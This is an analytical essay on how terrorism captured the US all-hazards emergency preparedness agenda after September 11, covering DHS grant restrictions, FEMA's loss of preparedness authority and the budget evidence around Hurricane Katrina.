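# Which threat captures an all-hazards agenda: salience, novelty and political sponsorship

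## What does it mean for one threat to capture an all-hazards agenda?

Emergency management is the work governments do to limit the harm from floods, hurricanes, fires, chemical spills, epidemics and attacks. Its guiding idea in the United States since the 1990s has been the all-hazards approach, which means preparing for all kinds of emergency through shared plans, staff, equipment and funds instead of a separate programme for each threat. *Homeland Security* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines the approach very broadly. The definition covers any large-scale emergency, whether a terrorist attack, an accident or a natural disaster, and includes preparation by state and local governments, businesses, charities and the general public.

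The all-hazards idea grew out of frustration with separate programmes for war and natural disasters. According to Patrick Roberts, in an essay for the Hoover Institution after Hurricane Katrina, Congress centralised civil defence, the protection of the population in a nuclear war, in 1950, but federal help after natural disasters stayed mostly ad hoc. By the late 1970s many agencies dealt with both, and they sometimes worked against each other. State and local leaders asked for a single policy, and in 1979 President Jimmy Carter combined more than 100 programmes into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). One participant compared the merger to mixing a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the eggs still in the carton. FEMA did not make "all hazards" the centre of its work until a new director, James Lee Witt, reorganised the agency in 1993.

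### Four phases and one plan

Emergency managers divide their work into four phases, which appear in FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), a handbook for state and local planners. Mitigation is lasting work done before a disaster to reduce the damage, such as zoning, enforcing building codes, buying out houses on flood plains, and fastening bookshelves and water heaters to the wall in earthquake zones. Preparedness deals with the risks that mitigation cannot remove, so a town assigns staff, writes plans, buys equipment, trains people and runs exercises. Response starts with the emergency itself and covers warning, evacuation, rescue and medical care. Recovery restores power and water first, and homes and businesses later. It also leads back to mitigation, because the months after a flood are a good time to move buildings out of the way of the next one. People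 remember the flood, money may be available, and the damage has already made people reconsider where to build.

The benefit of sharing preparations across hazards is clearest in the response phase. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) gives the example of floods, wildfires and chemical releases, which differ in speed and extent but can all lead a town to order an evacuation and open shelters. The general tasks are then the same. A town writes one basic plan, adds annexes for functions such as warning, evacuation and medical care, and puts hazard-specific details in an appendix.

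In 2005 GAO reviewed the 36 capabilities that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted first responders to have, and judged that 30 of them applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. DHS officials agreed with the count. The differences were mostly in prevention, since good intelligence may stop a terrorist but no known method will stop a hurricane. The result is strong support for the all-hazards idea, but it doesn't account for cost, and one specialised capability could easily cost more than several shared ones. Hazards that share a capability heading can also require different skills. Roberts points out in the Hoover Institution essay that planning for floods takes different expertise from planning for fires or chemical spills, and that a terrorist attack leaves a crime scene, where the FBI and the police take the lead, while after a flood the only job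 is rescue and recovery.

Another reason to share is to save money. A small agency cannot know whether hurricanes, earthquakes or oil spills will be the worst problem in a given year, but a programme that covers several of them is useful all year round. Sharing also helps an agency prepare for hazards it did not expect. FEMA's planners warned in 1996 that any list of hazards may leave something out, and recommended a plan flexible enough for unforeseen events. Their own handbook had such a gap. It has attachments for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and several other hazards, but the one for terrorism contains only the words "to be developed".

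Emergency managers use the term "dual use" for equipment or training that is bought for one threat but serves others, as it often does. Dual use works only if the people who need the equipment can get it. When Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in 1992, FEMA owned advanced satellite phones, but its national security division controlled them. With communications down, the hurricane team bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack.

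### Who does what

Local police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews, public works staff and health workers handle the first hours of nearly every emergency, and most emergencies never go beyond the local level. States help localities that are overwhelmed, respond first to certain emergencies themselves, and work with the federal government when they need its help. A state that cannot cope asks the president for a disaster declaration, which makes federal aid available.

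FEMA coordinates federal disaster aid, writes planning guidance and pays for some mitigation. It does not command the local fire department, and it has little control over where people build. On Dauphin Island in Alabama, for example, Hurricane Frederic flattened 140 homes in 1979, and five more hurricanes had struck by 2005. The islanders rebuilt after each one with the help of federal relief money. FEMA could not redirect the development because local officials controlled the zoning and building codes.

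DHS began work in 2003 and absorbed FEMA. Its first duty in law is to prevent terrorist attacks, though the same law also makes it a focal point for natural and man-made crises. By 2005 the department had two units in charge of preparedness. One contained FEMA, which ran federal disaster response, and oversaw the national system for managing incidents. The other contained the Office for Domestic Preparedness (ODP), a terrorism grants office transferred from the Justice Department, and distributed most of the preparedness grants for first responders, largely through state governors.

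This arrangement is now in doubt. In March 2025, *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) called for a bigger role for states and localities and told officials to recommend changes to preparedness policy that would "move away from an all-hazards approach". For critical infrastructure, the stated replacement is a "risk-informed approach". The two approaches differ less than their names suggest, because FEMA was already calling its own method "risk-based, all-hazard" in 1996. An executive order also cannot repeal the statute that tells FEMA's administrator to coordinate an all-hazards strategy. In October 2026, FEMA's head, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials to build up the reserves and skills to handle most disasters without federal help, according to a Politico report quoted in *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026). The administration had not announced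 any change by then and was still approving aid for weather disasters. Congress is considering a different reform, a bill that would take FEMA out of DHS, described in July in *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog* (Recamara, 2026). *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported that a House committee passed the bill in 2025 but that it had not reached a floor vote by mid-July 2026.

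### Capture and displacement

Agenda capture happens when one threat comes to dominate the priorities, money or rules of a programme nominally meant for many. The term does not imply that the dominance is a mistake. An all-hazards programme does not have to give every threat an equal share, and one threat's dominance may be justified if it is dangerous enough and had been neglected.

Official wording is a poor guide to whether one threat has captured an all-hazards agenda. In 2005 GAO found that the national response plan and the national system for managing incidents both took an all-hazards approach throughout, using neutral phrases such as "incident management". Yet over the previous four years DHS agencies had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion for preparedness, primarily for terrorist attacks.

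A threat can capture money, organisational authority or attention. Money is the easiest to count. Organisational authority is the power to write the rules, approve the plans and award the grants, and it can move without any change in the total budget. When department leaders took preparedness grants away from FEMA, its director at the time, Michael Brown, warned that the change would "fundamentally sever FEMA from its core functions". Attention is the time and thought that officials give to a threat, visible in the plans they draft and the exercises they run. The three can move in different directions in the same years. Roberts argues that natural disasters did not lose resources to terrorism, since grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005. On this account, however, states and localities were busy planning for terrorist attacks during that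 period and in many cases failed to refine their plans for natural disasters. If Roberts is right, budgets alone would not show most of the damage.

Hazards that lose out can be displaced in absolute or relative terms. Absolute displacement means that a hazard receives less money, staff or attention than before. Relative displacement means that its share of the total falls even though the amount it receives holds steady or grows. Suppose a state spends 80 on floods and 20 on terrorism, and its emergency budget then grows from 100 to 300. If it now spends 100 on floods and 200 on terrorism, the displacement is relative, because flood spending has risen by 20 but its share has fallen from 80 percent to 33 percent. If it instead spends 60 on floods and 240 on terrorism, the displacement is absolute, because flood spending has fallen by 20. In the first case, a flood manager's complaint of neglect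 and a budget official's reply that flood money has never been higher can both be true.

The two kinds can also occur together. Suppose one person in a small county writes all the emergency plans. The new terrorism money comes with new terrorism plans to write, but the planner's working week stays the same length, so the ten hours they take come out of the time for the flood plan. A relative displacement in money has then caused an absolute displacement in attention. However, if part of the 200 for terrorism buys dual-use equipment, such as radios that also work in a flood, then floods have gained more than 20, and the fall to 33 percent overstates their loss.

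### Salience, novelty and political sponsorship

Salience, novelty and political sponsorship may each explain why one threat captures an all-hazards agenda, and they are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

Salience is how prominent and vivid a threat is to the public and to officials at a given time. Hurricane Andrew was extremely salient in 1992, when it left 160,000 people homeless, although hurricanes had long been familiar in Florida. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event a focusing event, because it pushes a problem onto the policy agenda.

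Novelty is how new a threat is to the institutions that must deal with it, regardless of how vivid it is. A solvent that no fire department has ever handled is a novel hazard even if nobody outside the factory has heard of it. Officials can cite novelty as a reason for spending. DHS officials told GAO that they worried less about planning for natural disasters because they had so much experience and actuarial data on them, which they lacked for terrorism. The White House planners who drew up 15 scenarios for the department left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, along with other emergencies for which they thought responders already had well-tested capabilities. Greater familiarity with natural disasters may have been the real reason for these choices, but officials might also be expected to give that reason when law and presidential directives had already told them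 to put special emphasis on terrorism.

Political sponsorship is sustained support for treating a threat as a priority from people who control budgets, rules or appointments. Flood mitigation had this support in the 1990s, although it was neither new nor exciting. Its champion, Witt, ran FEMA and was close enough to President Bill Clinton to be invited to movie nights at the White House.

Each explanation implies a different course for the priority over time. A priority that rests on salience should weaken as memories of the event fade. One that rests on novelty should weaken as agencies gain experience and finish their plans, even if the public is still frightened. One that rests on political sponsorship can outlast both the memories and the novelty, and is most at risk when the sponsor leaves office. The attacks of September 11, 2001, are not enough on their own to tell these explanations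 apart, because all three factors were present. The attacks were extremely vivid, terrorism on that scale was new to almost every fire department in the country, and the president and Congress backed the response within weeks. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which one factor was present and another was missing.

The history of American emergency management bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people concerned with catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI could cause deaths on an enormous scale or even human extinction, worry about dilution. They expect an agenda broad enough to include bias, fraud and job loss to end up focused on those harms, which happen every day and have victims who can complain. Critics of extinction talk have the opposite concern, that speculation about the end of humanity draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.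 American emergency management looks like a fair test of the fear of dilution, and its history fits the critics' concern better. Its agenda was already broad, and FEMA had spent most of a decade organising itself around floods and storms, yet after 2001 terrorism, the rare and catastrophic threat, came to dominate. The open questions are why that happened and whether the same causes are at work in AI policy.

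## How did terrorism take over emergency preparedness after September 11?

The federal government cannot order a local fire department to prepare for one threat instead of another, but it can attach conditions to its money. Congress passed the first important conditions within weeks of the attacks, in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. The act became the legal basis for the State Homeland Security Grant, the largest of the new programmes, and GAO notes that the money is for preparing for and responding to terrorism. The general policy followed on December 17, 2003, when President George W. Bush signed *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-8* (2003), or Directive 8, in which he ordered DHS to write a national all-hazards preparedness goal, a statement of how well prepared the country should be.

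The goal was to set targets that "appropriately balance" the threat and scale of terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies with the resources needed to deal with them. GAO summarizes the directive as placing special emphasis on terrorism. The directive doesn't use that phrase, but it has short qualifiers with the same meaning throughout. State strategies should address areas at higher risk, "especially to terrorism", and officials should divide the money according to population, critical infrastructure and other risk factors, "particularly terrorism threats".

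The eleventh paragraph, which matters most for frequent hazards, reserves federal aid mainly for building the capacity to handle major events, again "especially terrorism", and not for supporting normal local operations. A hazard could therefore lose priority because it was ordinary or because it was natural. Both reasons applied to a river that floods the same few streets every spring, while only the second applied to a hurricane.

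Seven months before Hurricane Katrina, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney pointed out in *Recent Developments in U.S. Homeland Security Policies and Their Implications* (2005) that the directive defines prevention only in terms of terrorist acts and does not discuss mitigation, which had been a priority at FEMA under Witt.

### Fifteen scenarios

To turn the directive into something a fire chief could use, DHS started from 15 imagined emergencies that the White House's Homeland Security Council had drawn up. Twelve were attacks. They included a nuclear device, a dirty bomb, anthrax, plague, nerve agent, an exploding chlorine tank, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease and a cyber attack. The other three were a major earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic. (*First responders criticize fed priorities*, a 2005 article by the trade publication Nextgov, mentions only two natural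 disasters, apparently because it does not count influenza as one.)

The council left out floods and other hazards that it thought responders could already handle. It also left out any emergency whose demands would be a subset of those in a scenario already on the list. On that reasoning, a flood requires nothing that a hurricane does not. This approach is sensible for listing every task that responders might have to perform, but it does not establish how much of each capability a particular town needs, or how soon.

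DHS officials told GAO that they had focused on the consequences of events and not their probability, because the probability of a terrorist attack was so uncertain. That choice can change which threat ranks first. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people but has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any given year, while floods kill five people every year. A planner who looks only at consequences would rank the attack first, even though its expected toll is one death a year, compared with five from floods. GAO had long recommended considering probability as well. Some state and local officials also questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and why so many were terrorist attacks. DHS replied that it had never meant the scenarios as predictions or as a ranking of risks, only as the smallest set that would cover the whole range of demands on responders.

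From the scenarios DHS and its advisers worked down to a list of capabilities:

- They wrote out the tasks that each scenario would require and removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600.
- They picked out about 300 critical tasks, those needed to save lives, prevent serious injury, limit major property damage or carry out a homeland security mission. For the influenza scenario these included giving immunisations and coordinating medical services.
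- They grouped the critical tasks into 36 capabilities. One is mass prophylaxis, the ability to get preventive treatment to an entire affected population in time.

The resulting list of capabilities was much less weighted toward terrorism than the scenarios. DHS officials said responders would have to perform about 80 percent of the tasks whatever the scenario, and GAO's count had shown that most of the 36 capabilities served all hazards. DHS did label some ordinary work as terrorism-related. It tied the protection of critical infrastructure to terrorist attacks alone, yet GAO found that many of the tasks under that heading were traditional mitigation, such as rewriting zoning rules to reduce flood damage.

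The timing also counts against the scenarios as the main cause. DHS did not publish the *Interim National Preparedness Goal* (2005) until March 31, 2005, and it did not expect the system for matching grants to capability gaps to be fully working before October 2008. The lists therefore cannot explain what a city could buy in 2003 or 2004.

The scenarios are better evidence of how officials thought. The preface to the interim goal names both terrorism and natural disasters. Yet when the scenarios leaked that month, a DHS spokesman said they would help officials "prevent and respond to an act of terrorism", as the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Officials outline scenarios for terror training*. In *The Red Pill*, an angry essay that the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) published after Katrina, Tierney goes further, saying that the hurricane and the earthquake got onto the list only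 because a few senior officials kept pressing for them. Tierney gives no source for this, and it is best treated as an insider's report.

### What the grants would pay for

The restrictions that mattered in 2003 and 2004 came from statutes and from the rules that ODP, the terrorism grants office, wrote under them. Besides the State Homeland Security Grant, Congress had also limited two other large programmes to terrorism, one for big cities and one for counterterrorism policing. Together the three accounted for almost three-quarters of the money Congress gave DHS for first responders in fiscal 2005. The two main all-hazards programmes, one for state emergency planning and one for fire departments, were older and smaller.

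The Department of Homeland Security's *Fiscal Year 2004 Urban Areas Security Initiative Grant Program*, the application kit for that year, gives the purpose of the grants as helping large urban areas prevent, respond to and recover from terrorism. The Office for Domestic Preparedness divided $675 million among 50 areas with a formula that combined threat estimates, critical assets and population density, none of which measured exposure to storms or floods. New Orleans and its neighbouring parishes received $7,152,827, slightly less than Baton Rouge.

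The money went first to an agency chosen by the governor, which had to pass at least 80 percent of it to the urban area within 60 days. A working group of local officials decided how to spend it, but every purchase had to serve a written homeland security strategy. ODP also specified what was eligible. The Department of Homeland Security's fiscal 2003 application kit listed authorised equipment, exercise costs and training costs separately. The 2004 rules for cities excluded construction, which would have ruled out most physical flood protection.

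Other programmes had similar limits. ODP's *Homeland Security Preparedness Training Program Grant Application Guidance Kit* for fiscal 2004 describes the training it would fund as preparation for terrorist incidents involving weapons of mass destruction. In its *Metropolitan Medical Response System (MMRS) Fiscal Year 2004 Program Continuation Grant Guidance*, DHS encouraged cities to seek money for pandemic preparedness from other sources, such as the Department of Health and Human Services. The same guidance barred cities from using two federal grants to pay for the same thing, so this advice may have reflected a concern about duplicate funding more than a judgement about influenza.

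The grants also took up time. Local governments had to help prepare spending plans and progress reports, but could spend no more than 3 percent of a 2004 urban grant on managing it. According to the SSRC essay, the head of emergency management in a large southern city told Tierney early in 2005 that "we just fill out forms and manage DHS grants", though this is only one official's complaint.

### Boats and exercises

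Terry Ebbert, the director of homeland security and public safety in New Orleans, asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed aluminium boats so that the police and fire departments could rescue people trapped by flooding, but was refused under the limits on equipment. Ebbert told the House committee investigating the response to Katrina that ODP's rules tied nearly all spending to weapons of mass destruction and that the department's new all-hazards focus remained "elusive" (*A Failure of Initiative*, 2006).

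The committee relied on Ebbert's own testimony for this, which he gave in December 2005, when officials at every level had reason to blame someone else for the flood. Still, the refusal fits the stated purpose of the grants. New Orleans also kept planning for hurricanes. In *Prepared Statement of Colonel Terry Ebbert*, written for a Senate committee the next month, Ebbert (2006) said that the four parishes in the grant region planned and trained together for natural disasters as well as terrorism, and worked extensively on a hurricane evacuation plan. By his count, that plan moved more than 1.2 million people out before Katrina. In New Orleans, the terrorism priority seems to have affected what officials could buy more than what they planned for.

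In Alabama, the focus on terrorism affected what responders rehearsed. The state held or joined about 50 exercises a year, from tabletop discussions to full-scale drills. State officials told the House committee that federal funding rules required almost all of these to include a terrorist threat, although the officials thought natural disasters were much more likely.

Because different hazards require many of the same response tasks, the damage was probably smaller than the number of exercises suggests. The House committee observed that a weapon of mass destruction might be little more than a pretext for testing an ordinary evacuation plan. But a hurricane gives days of warning and can cut off several counties at once, and a drill built around a sudden attack in one place would probably not give responders practice with either.

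Hurricane exercises continued under another budget. On July 8, 2004, the House homeland security committee held a hearing, *Practice Makes Perfect* (2004), on "exercising terrorism scenarios". Two weeks later, officials from 50 parish, state, federal and volunteer organisations finished an exercise in Baton Rouge about an imaginary hurricane, Pam. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a storm that had winds of 120 miles an hour, sent a surge over the levees around New Orleans and destroyed at least 500,000 buildings. A catastrophic planning programme that FEMA had proposed funded the exercise. Louisiana's largest hurricane exercise of the period therefore depended on the agency that was losing its preparedness work to ODP.

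### What responders told GAO

The New Orleans and Alabama cases both came to light because of Katrina, but GAO had collected wider evidence before the storm. Between May 2004 and May 2005, its auditors studied ten states and 31 local jurisdictions and asked a fixed set of questions at 69 first responder departments, including police, fire, ambulance, public health and public works. They also interviewed state officials and professional associations.

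GAO chose the places to include large and small populations, rich and poor states, ports, borders, tribal lands and different kinds of local government. Within each state, it usually paired places of different sizes. The selection also depended on who was available and on travel schedules. The sample was not random, and GAO warns that the results do not apply to departments it did not interview.

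Of the 69 departments, 39 answered a question about whether DHS's training programmes, exercises and grants were focused on all hazards, and 31 disagreed that they were. That is about four in five of those who answered, but only 45 percent of all 69. The results do not rule out that most of the other 30 were content and the dissatisfied were a minority. A related question about the difficulties departments faced did not have this gap in responses, and 37 of the 69 said they needed more freedom to spend grants on the events most likely to happen in their area.

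The departments also had an interest in the answer, since nearly all grant recipients would like fewer conditions, but their reasons were practical. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Others wanted equipment that crews could use every day, because people forget how to operate equipment they rarely use. One official worried about equipment "rotting on the shelf".

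Some of the interviews support DHS's position. Twelve departments named radiological and biological attacks among the emergencies they were least prepared for and most worried about, as one would expect if terrorism money was filling a real gap. State and local officials said they had found all-hazards uses for most of the equipment and training they received. Sixty-one departments reported that their emergency plans covered the full range of hazards. Like New Orleans, these departments apparently had broad plans but much narrower federal funding to carry them out.

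DHS did not object to GAO's draft, but its officials defended the grants. They told the auditors that the rules had allowed dual-use purchases even before fiscal 2005, that the department had promoted this flexibility more actively in that year's programme, and that states with doubts should have asked. Suzanne Mencer, a former director of ODP, made a similar argument after Katrina in a press interview quoted in *A Failure of Initiative*. She said that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in a terrorist attack, and that some local officials had misread the wording about weapons of mass destruction as a ban on things like radios. A colleague, Tim Beres, said that more than $1 billion of fiscal 2004 grants had been spent on dual-use equipment, including $925 million on communications equipment that different agencies could use together and $140 million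 on chemical protection suits.

The radios strongly support DHS's case, since they are as useful in a flood as after a bombing. The suits would help with a chemical spill but hardly at all in a storm. If Mencer described the rule correctly, New Orleans might have won its boats by arguing that terrorists could blow up a levee, and GAO's list of matching emergencies pairs floods with the sabotage of dams and dikes. But cities had to explain how boats would help after an attack, with no matching requirement to explain how chemical suits would help in a flood. A small department that was unsure of the rules and afraid of having a purchase rejected would have had good reason to stick to the obvious terrorism items. So DHS could be right that the rules permitted dual use even if the responders were also right that the programme was not focused on all hazards.

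After Katrina, DHS still tied its state grants to terrorism. Its fiscal 2006 guidance, issued in December 2005, opened the grants to preparation for other catastrophic events, "provided that these activities also build capabilities that relate to terrorism".

### FEMA loses the grants

While these rules were taking shape, responsibility for preparedness was moving from FEMA to ODP. FEMA had been an independent agency with Cabinet-level status since 1993, according to the PBS News Hour's *FEMA Faces Intense Scrutiny* (2005). The idea of folding it into a larger security organisation predated the attacks, and a Heritage Foundation paper traces it to several earlier studies, including one by the Hart-Rudman commission on national security in February 2001.

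FEMA could have joined the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) without losing preparedness. In 2002 President Bush proposed putting all terrorism preparedness inside FEMA, so that states and cities would deal with one office. Congress instead divided the work between FEMA and the Office for Domestic Preparedness (ODP), which had close ties to law enforcement. Both entered DHS on March 1, 2003, according to grant notices from DHS and ODP.

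FEMA's share then shrank quickly. For fiscal 2004 Congress transferred the firefighter grants to ODP. In September 2003 Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, proposed to move most of the remaining state and local grants there too. He overruled the objections of Brown, FEMA's director, and in January 2004 DHS placed ODP in a new office for state and local preparedness. FEMA lost the state emergency planning grants, the medical response programme for cities and the volunteer programme Citizen Corps, all of which had uses well beyond terrorism.

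The authority to write plans also moved. The law that created DHS had assigned FEMA's part of the department to combine the existing federal emergency plans into a single national response plan. DHS first gave the job to the Transportation Security Administration, the airport screening agency, which hired a contractor. When some first responders disliked the contractor's draft, the secretary's staff took over. DHS also assigned the all-hazards goal that Bush had ordered in Directive 8 to the new office that contained ODP, so an office with a terrorism background wrote the national standard for every kind of emergency. GAO found that the standard was still mostly all-hazards, so the move changed control of the money more than the content of the documents.

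Tierney saw the result as a second system for managing emergencies, largely separate from the existing one and modeled on policing. Similar changes were happening in some cities. In New York, a former head of the mayor's emergency management office complained publicly that the city was handing authority over emergencies to the police, who had a poor record of coordinating with other agencies.

The last step before Katrina was a plan to take away FEMA's remaining preparedness work. In the summer of 2005 Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, announced a separate Preparedness Directorate built around ODP, with FEMA reporting directly to the secretary and concentrating on response and recovery. In a March 2005 memo, Brown had asked for all preparedness to return to FEMA's part of the department, arguing that the earlier transfers had split one all-hazards mission into "two artificially separate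 preparedness categories". State emergency managers opposed Chertoff's plan for similar reasons, but the International Association of Fire Chiefs welcomed it.

Chertoff argued that preparedness also includes preventing attacks and protecting targets, and that a directorate covering all of this could draw on the Coast Guard and the intelligence units as well as FEMA. Such a directorate could in principle have served every hazard, and it would at least have ended the division between two preparedness offices. But it would have moved the people who prepared for floods further from the people who responded to them. Chertoff was still describing the directorate in the future tense in October 2005, so any harm reorganisation did to the Katrina response must have come from the transfers of 2003 and 2004.

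After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a law in 2006 that required new national preparedness policies, and in 2011 President Barack Obama issued a directive to carry out much of that requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* quotes the directive's list of the greatest threats, which includes terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and "catastrophic natural disasters". The list now covered hurricanes on the scale of Katrina as well as terrorism, but it did not mention ordinary floods.

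## Were frequent hazards deprived, and did that worsen the response to Katrina?

The terrorism grants came with tight restrictions, but most of the money was new, so a city that could not spend it on flood boats might still have had as much money for floods as before the attacks. Some critics of the Bush administration went further and argued that spending on terrorism took money away from preparing for natural disasters and left the country unprepared when Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. Budget figures can show whether money was taken away, but whether that left the country unprepared depends on what FEMA could have done in New Orleans with more money, staff or practice.

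### Grants to states and cities

For fiscal 2005, the budget year in which Katrina struck, Congress appropriated about $1,100 million for the State Homeland Security Grant, $885 million for the big-city programme and $400 million for counterterrorism policing. By GAO's count, it also appropriated $180 million for state emergency planning, $715 million for fire departments and $65 million for smaller all-hazards programmes. Terrorism programmes received $2,385 million of the $3,345 million total, or about 71 percent.

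Floods and storms got less funding than the remaining 29 percent suggests, because fire departments received about three-quarters of the all-hazards money. Fires are frequent, and fire crews also respond to most other emergencies, but a new fire engine does little to help plan an evacuation. The state planning grant was about 5 percent of the total.

Funding for both terrorism and all-hazards programmes had grown since 2001, though GAO found that all-hazards funding grew more slowly. The state terrorism grant rose from $109 million, and the forerunner of the big-city programme from $21 million. This supports Patrick Roberts, who argues in the Hoover Institution essay that natural-disaster money was not diverted to terrorism. But History News Network's *Desert, Storm*, an excerpt from a Slate article, reports a cut of a third in the main FEMA grants to state and local emergency managers, from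 $270 million at the time of the attacks to $180 million by August 2004.

The most likely explanation is that the $270 million covers much more than the grant. Keith Bea's 2002 study for the Congressional Research Service, *Federal Emergency Management Agency Funding for Homeland Security and Other Activities*, lists $369 million for FEMA's whole emergency management and planning account in fiscal 2001. That included $100 million for the new firefighter grants, and the remaining $269 million included $25 million for mitigation. The state planning grant was only $133 million in fiscal 2002, including $16 million for terrorism. If it was about the same size in 2001, it rose by roughly a third by 2005 instead of falling by a third. Congress may have cut the grant between 2001 and 2002, but comparing a whole account with one grant inside it cannot establish that.

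Even if the $270 million figure were right, the planning and firefighter grants together would have grown from $370 million in 2001 to $895 million in 2005. Terrorism's share of the combined grants would have risen from about 26 percent in 2001 on that figure, or 36 percent on the lower one, to 71 percent in 2005. Either way, the grants show a large relative displacement of frequent hazards, but the group as a whole shows no absolute displacement.

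President Bush's budget request for fiscal 2006 would have cut funding for all-hazards programmes in absolute terms. According to GAO, it would have lowered their funding from $960 million to about $720 million while raising funding for terrorism programmes to about $2.6 billion. Fire departments would have borne $215 million of the $240 million cut. But this was only a request, and the fiscal year it covered began a month after Katrina.

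Federal grants were only one source of money. According to History News Network, the professional association of state emergency managers warned that state emergency agencies' budgets were declining, and that the cuts fell hardest on poor states, many of them prone to disasters. Those states lost money in absolute terms, although their own finances may have been the cause.

### Mitigation

The evidence of an absolute loss is stronger for mitigation. *Using Organizations*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow (2005), says that FEMA's mitigation funds were halved under the Bush administration, and History News Network makes the same claim. Neither gives dollar amounts, and a national total would be hard to interpret because one of the main sources of funds, the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, paid out only after a major disaster. If the government halves what a state can claim after each disaster,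 a flooded town gets half as much, but the national total can still rise in a year with many disasters.

The floods of May 2004 in northeast Iowa suggest how the change affected local areas. They devastated more than 200 homes and businesses, and there was not enough money afterwards for mitigation. Perrow adds that the government rejected mitigation funds for Louisiana, but it cannot have rejected all of them, because the state received about $31 million through FEMA's three mitigation programmes in fiscal 2003 to 2005, more than Alabama or Mississippi.

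It is less clear that terrorism caused the loss. Months before the attacks, the administration had moved to end Project Impact, a mitigation programme from the Clinton years. According to Bea, the administration's fiscal 2002 budget also proposed cutting the federal share of post-disaster mitigation projects from 75 percent to 50 percent, which Congress did not approve. The next budget proposed replacing the post-disaster grants with $300 million in pre-disaster grants for which communities would compete. Joe Allbaugh, then FEMA's director, had told Congress that the country did too little mitigation in advance.

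This looks more like a dispute about how to fund mitigation, and how much the federal government should pay, than a transfer of money from floods to terrorism. The administration wanted to spend less on post-disaster mitigation before terrorism became its main concern. The focus on terrorism may have made cuts easier to pass, since fewer people in Washington were paying attention to floods.

### What FEMA lost inside DHS

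In his March 2005 memo, Michael Brown claimed that FEMA's operating budget, not counting disaster aid, had shrunk permanently by 14.8 percent since the agency joined DHS. He also said FEMA had lost $80 million in fiscal 2003 and $90 million in fiscal 2004. Andrew Maner, the department's chief financial officer, denied that most of these adjustments were permanent cuts. *A Failure of Initiative* reproduces the department's own list of transfers, which adds up almost exactly to Brown's totals, so the two men seem to have agreed on the amounts but disagreed about whether most of them were permanent cuts.

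| Where the money went (millions of dollars) | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of disaster relief, by the DHS inspector general | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Preparedness work that moved to ODP | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| DHS start-up costs, from unspent 2002 funds | 30.6 | – |
| DHS start-up costs, from 2003 funds | 12.0 | – |
| General cut to pay for departmental management | – | 34.0 |
| A shortfall at the airport security agency | 5.5 | – |
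| Shared websites and central services | – | 5.4 |
| Total | 80.1 | 89.4 |

Bea records that Congress had already moved $21.6 million a year out of disaster relief for audits in 2001 and 2002, before DHS existed. The $38.6 million for preparedness moved to ODP with the work, so FEMA lost authority as well as money. At least the 2003 portion came from an office that President Bush had created to coordinate preparations for weapons of mass destruction. Maner said the $30.6 million was left over from the Winter Olympics.

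The remaining $57 million or so, a third of the two-year total, went to other parts of DHS or to shared services, and FEMA did not hand over any emergency work in return. FEMA lost that money outright, but the loss was much smaller than Brown claimed. Richard Weitz's *FEMA, DHS, and Katrina* (2006) puts FEMA's core budget at slightly under $1 billion a year. A 14.8 percent cut to that budget would be almost $150 million, so Brown was probably using a narrower base or counting programmes that had moved elsewhere.

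Small sums can still matter to an agency whose main job is coordination. In 2004, FEMA gave up $34 million for departmental management, 40 times what it had spent on the Hurricane Pam exercise by the time funding for that exercise ended.

### Thirty of thirty-six capabilities

Defenders of DHS argued that terrorism money also strengthened the response to other hazards. Weitz writes that comparing what FEMA spent on terrorism and on natural disasters cannot prove neglect when the same response system serves both. A Heritage Foundation paper argues similarly, and both cite GAO's finding that 30 of the department's 36 target capabilities applied to all hazards.

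Preparing for terrorism overlapped with preparing for other disasters. GAO judged that all 21 response capabilities, all three recovery capabilities, planning, communications and four of the five protection capabilities applied to every kind of emergency. The exceptions were the five prevention capabilities and the one for protecting critical infrastructure. Of the 54 first-responder departments that answered a question about response, 37 said that responding to a terrorist attack was similar to responding to other disasters. One expert told GAO that managing the Pentagon scene on September 11 had combined five ordinary jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

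However, the count ignores cost, and some of its headings are very broad. GAO classed the response to weapons of mass destruction as an all-hazards capability because DHS had put it under the same heading as ordinary chemical spills. A county could spend its whole grant on chemical suits, and all of it would fall under an all-hazards heading.

Something similar happened in Shelby County, Alabama. According to History News Network, the emergency manager Don Greene received $250,000 for chemical warfare suits but could not get money for an emergency operations centre, which would have improved communications during tornadoes. "I really don't think Osama Bin Laden wants to attack Shelby County", he said. Running an operations centre is one of the 30 shared capabilities. Buying the centre instead of the suits would have improved the county's tornado response without changing the number of shared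 capabilities.

The count also does not measure practice. DHS defined a capability as a combination of planning, organisation, people, equipment, training and exercises. But GAO found that equipment made up 78 percent of planned spending under the state terrorism grant and 74 percent under the big-city grant. Planning was the next largest category, at about 10 percent. Of the 69 departments GAO interviewed, 48 reported trouble paying for needs such as staff, maintenance and equipment. GAO also noted that the lack of comparable performance standards made it difficult to tell what effect the grants were having.

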